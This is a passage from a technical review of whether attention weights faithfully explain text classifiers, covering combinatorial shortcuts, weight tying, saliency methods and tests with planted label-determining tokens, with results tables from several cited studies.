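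Regularisation can make attention weights a worse description of how much each hidden state contributes to the output. In a model with severe leakage, the token-level logits are nearly equal, so each state's contribution is almost proportional to its weight. For token-level logits of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.1 and attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the contributions make up 9%, 81% and 10% of the final logit. The heatmap describes these contributions almost exactly, although the states don't represent their words and changing the weights would barely change the final logit. Tying spreads the token-level logits apart, so the weights affect the output more but no longer describe the contributions on their own.

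If the aim of tying is to produce better explanations, it makes little sense to display only the attention weights. Each word can easily be coloured according to α_t ℓ_t instead, with one colour for positive contributions and another for negative ones, since the model already has everything needed to calculate the product. Serrano and Smith, and later Chrysostomou and Aletras, found that a similar product, attention multiplied by a gradient, usually identified influential positions better than attention alone.

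### Why a hidden state receives attention

Even α_t ℓ_t explains only the final step. It shows what the classifier received from each position, but not why the attention component weighted the positions as it did.

In a bidirectional LSTM, each attention score depends on a hidden state that can contain information from the whole text, and the softmax normalises that score against all the others. A word can therefore determine the prediction by redirecting attention, even if it receives almost none itself. In "despite a dull start, superb", suppose "dull" and "superb" have token-level logits of −3 and 3, and the other words have logits of 0. Suppose also that "dull" and "superb" get attention weights of 0.1 and 0.8 when "despite" is present, and 0.6 and 0.3 when it is removed, while the logits stay the same. Removing "despite" then lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.89 to 0.29 and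 reverses the decision, although an attention heatmap of the original sentence would barely shade the word because its weight is at most 0.1.

Deleting "despite" and rerunning the whole model would reveal this influence. Replacing the attention weights can't, because the replacement happens after the model has calculated them. A gradient that holds the weights fixed, as Jain and Wallace's did, can't reveal it either.

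In an extreme case, the position of the highlighted word can reveal the class. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, call this a combinatorial shortcut. They imagine a classifier that highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one, whatever the words are. The rest of the model can then identify the class from the highlighted position, so accuracy might be good even though the heatmap would be useless.

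They tested whether this happens on IMDB by adding four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every review. The query was based on the whole review, but attention could fall only on the review's first five tokens and the four added ones. The attention weights applied directly to fixed word embeddings, with no LSTM to move information between positions beforehand. One version of the model added up the weighted embeddings, and another processed them with a network that could also use their positions.

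The table gives the average share of attention on the added tokens in the training reviews, over ten runs:

| Model after attention | Reviews | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | Positive | 68.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 68.3% |
| Simple sum | Negative | 0.1% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 18.5% | 93.5% |
| Position-aware network | Positive | 16.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 17.0% |
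| Position-aware network | Negative | 1.3% | 20.2% | 50.4% | 13.3% | 85.2% |

The tokens appeared in every review, so their presence gave no information about sentiment. But the model learned to attend to "A" in positive reviews and to the other three in negative ones. Bai and colleagues suggest that it learned this pattern because the embedding of "A" happens to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the others are closer to "bad".

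This is a serious counterexample to the elimination argument. Every vector that receives attention represents exactly its own token, so there is no leakage or blockage. Bai and colleagues didn't replace the learned weights, but moving the attention from "A" to "B" would presumably change many predictions from positive to negative, which would make the model fragile too. Yet the heatmap would highlight the letter "A" as the explanation for a positive review.

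The heatmap is accurate in one sense, since the classifier did receive the embedding of "A". But the evidence came from the words the model used to form its query. The experiment also strongly favoured this behaviour, because most of each review could affect the prediction only through the weights. An ordinary BiLSTM classifier can attend to every position, so it has less need for such a code.

Tying offers some protection here that fragility doesn't measure. With a fixed query, a hidden state that equals its word's embedding has the same attention score u in every text. The ratio of two words' weights is then

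α_A / α_B = exp(u_A − u_B)

which is also the same in every text, so attention couldn't favour "A" in positive reviews and "B" in negative ones. Real tied models only approach this limit, and the protection disappears if the query depends on the text, as it did in the experiment. This is a good reason to use a fixed query.

Bai and colleagues tested two remedies. The first trains the rest of the model with random attention weights, freezes it, and then trains only the attention component. In the simple-sum model, this reduced the added tokens' share of attention to 6.9% in positive reviews and 20.6% in negative ones. The second gives each training text the weight P(y)/P(y | m), where y is its label and m its attention pattern, so texts whose attention pattern strongly predicts their label count for less. This reduced the share to 6.5% in positive reviews and 6.7% in negative ones. In the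 position-aware model, reweighting left the added tokens with about 20% of the attention, but the share was nearly the same for both classes, so it no longer indicated the label.

Random attention might backfire in a recurrent classifier because an LSTM, unlike fixed embeddings, can adapt to it. When attention falls on unpredictable positions, the LSTM can lower its loss by putting evidence about the whole text into every hidden state, which would be lateral information leakage. Freezing the LSTM during the random stage would avoid this, but the LSTM would then need some other training first.

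### Human relevance as a standard

Tutek and Šnajder define faithfulness by human judgements of relevance. This merges faithfulness with plausibility, which makes it harder to argue that greater fragility shows greater faithfulness. The hockey classifier that relies on one fan's e-mail address could be extremely fragile and put all its attention on the address, but its heatmap would still be unfaithful by this definition.

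The definition also conflicts with their measure of fragility. They point out that any text has infinitely many good explanations, because attention can be redistributed among the relevant words. If all of these are equally faithful, an unchanged prediction is a concern only when attention has moved to irrelevant words. Uniform and shuffled weights redistribute attention among the relevant words and also move it to irrelevant ones. A test that fits the definition would make these two changes separately, which requires labels for the relevant words.

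Tutek and Šnajder ask for datasets with such labels. They also say that their methods are not foolproof, and their main concern is that a single bad explanation could have consequences when people use it to make decisions. They contrast Rudin's view of this risk with Lipton's. Rudin holds that if even a small fraction of a model's explanations are wrong, one can't trust the others. Lipton would still trust a model that makes mistakes if humans would make mistakes on the same cases. An average drop in F1 meets neither standard, because it doesn't identify which heatmaps are wrong.

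Human labels would improve the evidence on plausibility. To test faithfulness, researchers need texts in which they know what the model used.

### Using saliency methods instead

Bastings and Filippova think the effort to repair attention is mostly misplaced. They argue that most researchers who use attention as an explanation want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the person who needs this information is usually a developer. Saliency methods address that goal directly. Unlike attention weights, they typically account for the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, so they include a word's influence on other hidden states and on the attention weights.

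They also reject the argument that attention is more convenient. Calculating the gradient takes one line of code in common software. It requires a backward pass as well as the forward pass that attention needs, but this still takes very little computation. Even in translation, where attention heatmaps first became popular, Ding and colleagues found that saliency methods matched words with their translations better than attention did.

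Bastings and Filippova acknowledge limits to their position. They don't recommend any particular saliency method, and they accept that some are unreliable. They also accept that attention can be useful for other purposes, citing a study in which attention trained with human supervision helped people finish a task faster.

Flaws in saliency methods don't make attention any more faithful, so pointing to their unreliability is an obvious reply but not a very good one. The image experiment that Chaszczewicz describes is a reason to be careful with these methods, though she adds that even such checks are inconclusive because the result depends on the combination of method, model and task.

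Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, argue instead that an explanation should use the mechanisms central to a model's design. They accept that attention weights do not directly determine the model's output, so they multiply the weights by gradients and divide the credit among words using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each player adds to every possible team.

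In the simplest version, the value of a group of words is the sum of their individual scores. Each word adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value equals its original score. The method's usefulness therefore comes from the gradients, not the game theory. However, Eggen and colleagues set negative gradients to zero, which removes evidence against the predicted class.

The best reply is that a saliency method explains a model as it is, whereas tying produces a model that is easier to explain, so the two aren't really alternatives. If a tied model's hidden states represent their words, α_t ℓ_t divides its final logit exactly between positions, without the choices that some saliency methods require, such as a reference input for Integrated Gradients. Even then, a developer would need a saliency method or a deletion test to find words like "despite". Tying also doesn't help someone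 who has to explain an existing model trained without the penalty, and for that person Bastings and Filippova's advice seems right.

### Tests with planted causes

Researchers can get around the lack of a known correct answer by putting one into the training data. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted special tokens that determine a text's label, then tested whether saliency methods could find them. They used three kinds of rule:

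- *Single token.* One token means class 0 and another means class 1.
- *Token in context.* The same tokens determine the class only if a third special token is also present.
- *Ordered pair.* Both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the class.

They added enough of these texts to make each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone was not a reliable clue.

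To confirm that the models used the planted rules, the researchers made test sets in which every label followed the rule. The bidirectional LSTMs trained on the mixed data were at least 99.8% accurate, while those trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the first group's predictions.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked first under the single-token rule, or in the top two under the other rules. Each cell gives figures for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. SST2 is a two-class version of SST, and the Toxicity task is to identify abusive Wikipedia comments.

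| Model and method | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, size of gradient | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.67 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |
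| BERT, size of gradient | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |

Here Integrated Gradients starts from the logit and uses an all-zero reference, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

For LSTMs, three of the four methods found a single planted token almost every time, but none was reliable on every rule that involved two tokens. On most of these two-token rules, gradient size was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM, for which it found only about half of the planted tokens. On the Toxicity data, a developer would have had to go an average of 26 places down its ranking for the LSTM to find both tokens of the context rule. Each model was trained only once, so small differences don't mean much.

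The results also help interpret earlier comparisons between attention and gradients. By the chain rule, the derivative that Jain and Wallace used equals the gradient multiplied by the word's embedding. This is the gradient × input method, except that they held attention fixed and dropped the sign. If the planted tests are a guide, this measure is a good standard for predictions that depend on one word but a poor one for predictions that depend on a combination of words.

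Bastings and colleagues didn't test attention, but they mention that Zhou and colleagues (2021) examined how faithfully attention highlights words known to correlate with the label. Tutek and Šnajder's 2020 experiments included no planted causes, so they don't show whether tying helps attention highlight them.

Such a test would be a much better basis for their conclusion than fragility. Researchers could train a base model and a tied model on the same planted data, then rank the words by α_t and by α_t ℓ_t. With a single planted token, leakage would let the base model attend to a different position and still predict correctly, whereas a well-tied model should have to attend to the token itself. The ordered pair would test for the opposite fault, a penalty that removes too much context. If tying made every hidden state equal to its embedding, the model would give the same prediction for both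 orders and score 50%.

Even a good result would apply mainly to simple rules based on particular words. Chaszczewicz notes that success on data with known causes doesn't necessarily carry over to real data. Bastings and colleagues warn that other kinds of shortcut, or models of a different size or depth, might give different results. Their tests with planted shortcuts covered LSTMs and BERT, and the 2025 and 2026 studies used transformers. None of these experiments included state-space models, a newer family of networks that also carry a memory from word to word, so they don't show whether hidden states in those models have the same problem.
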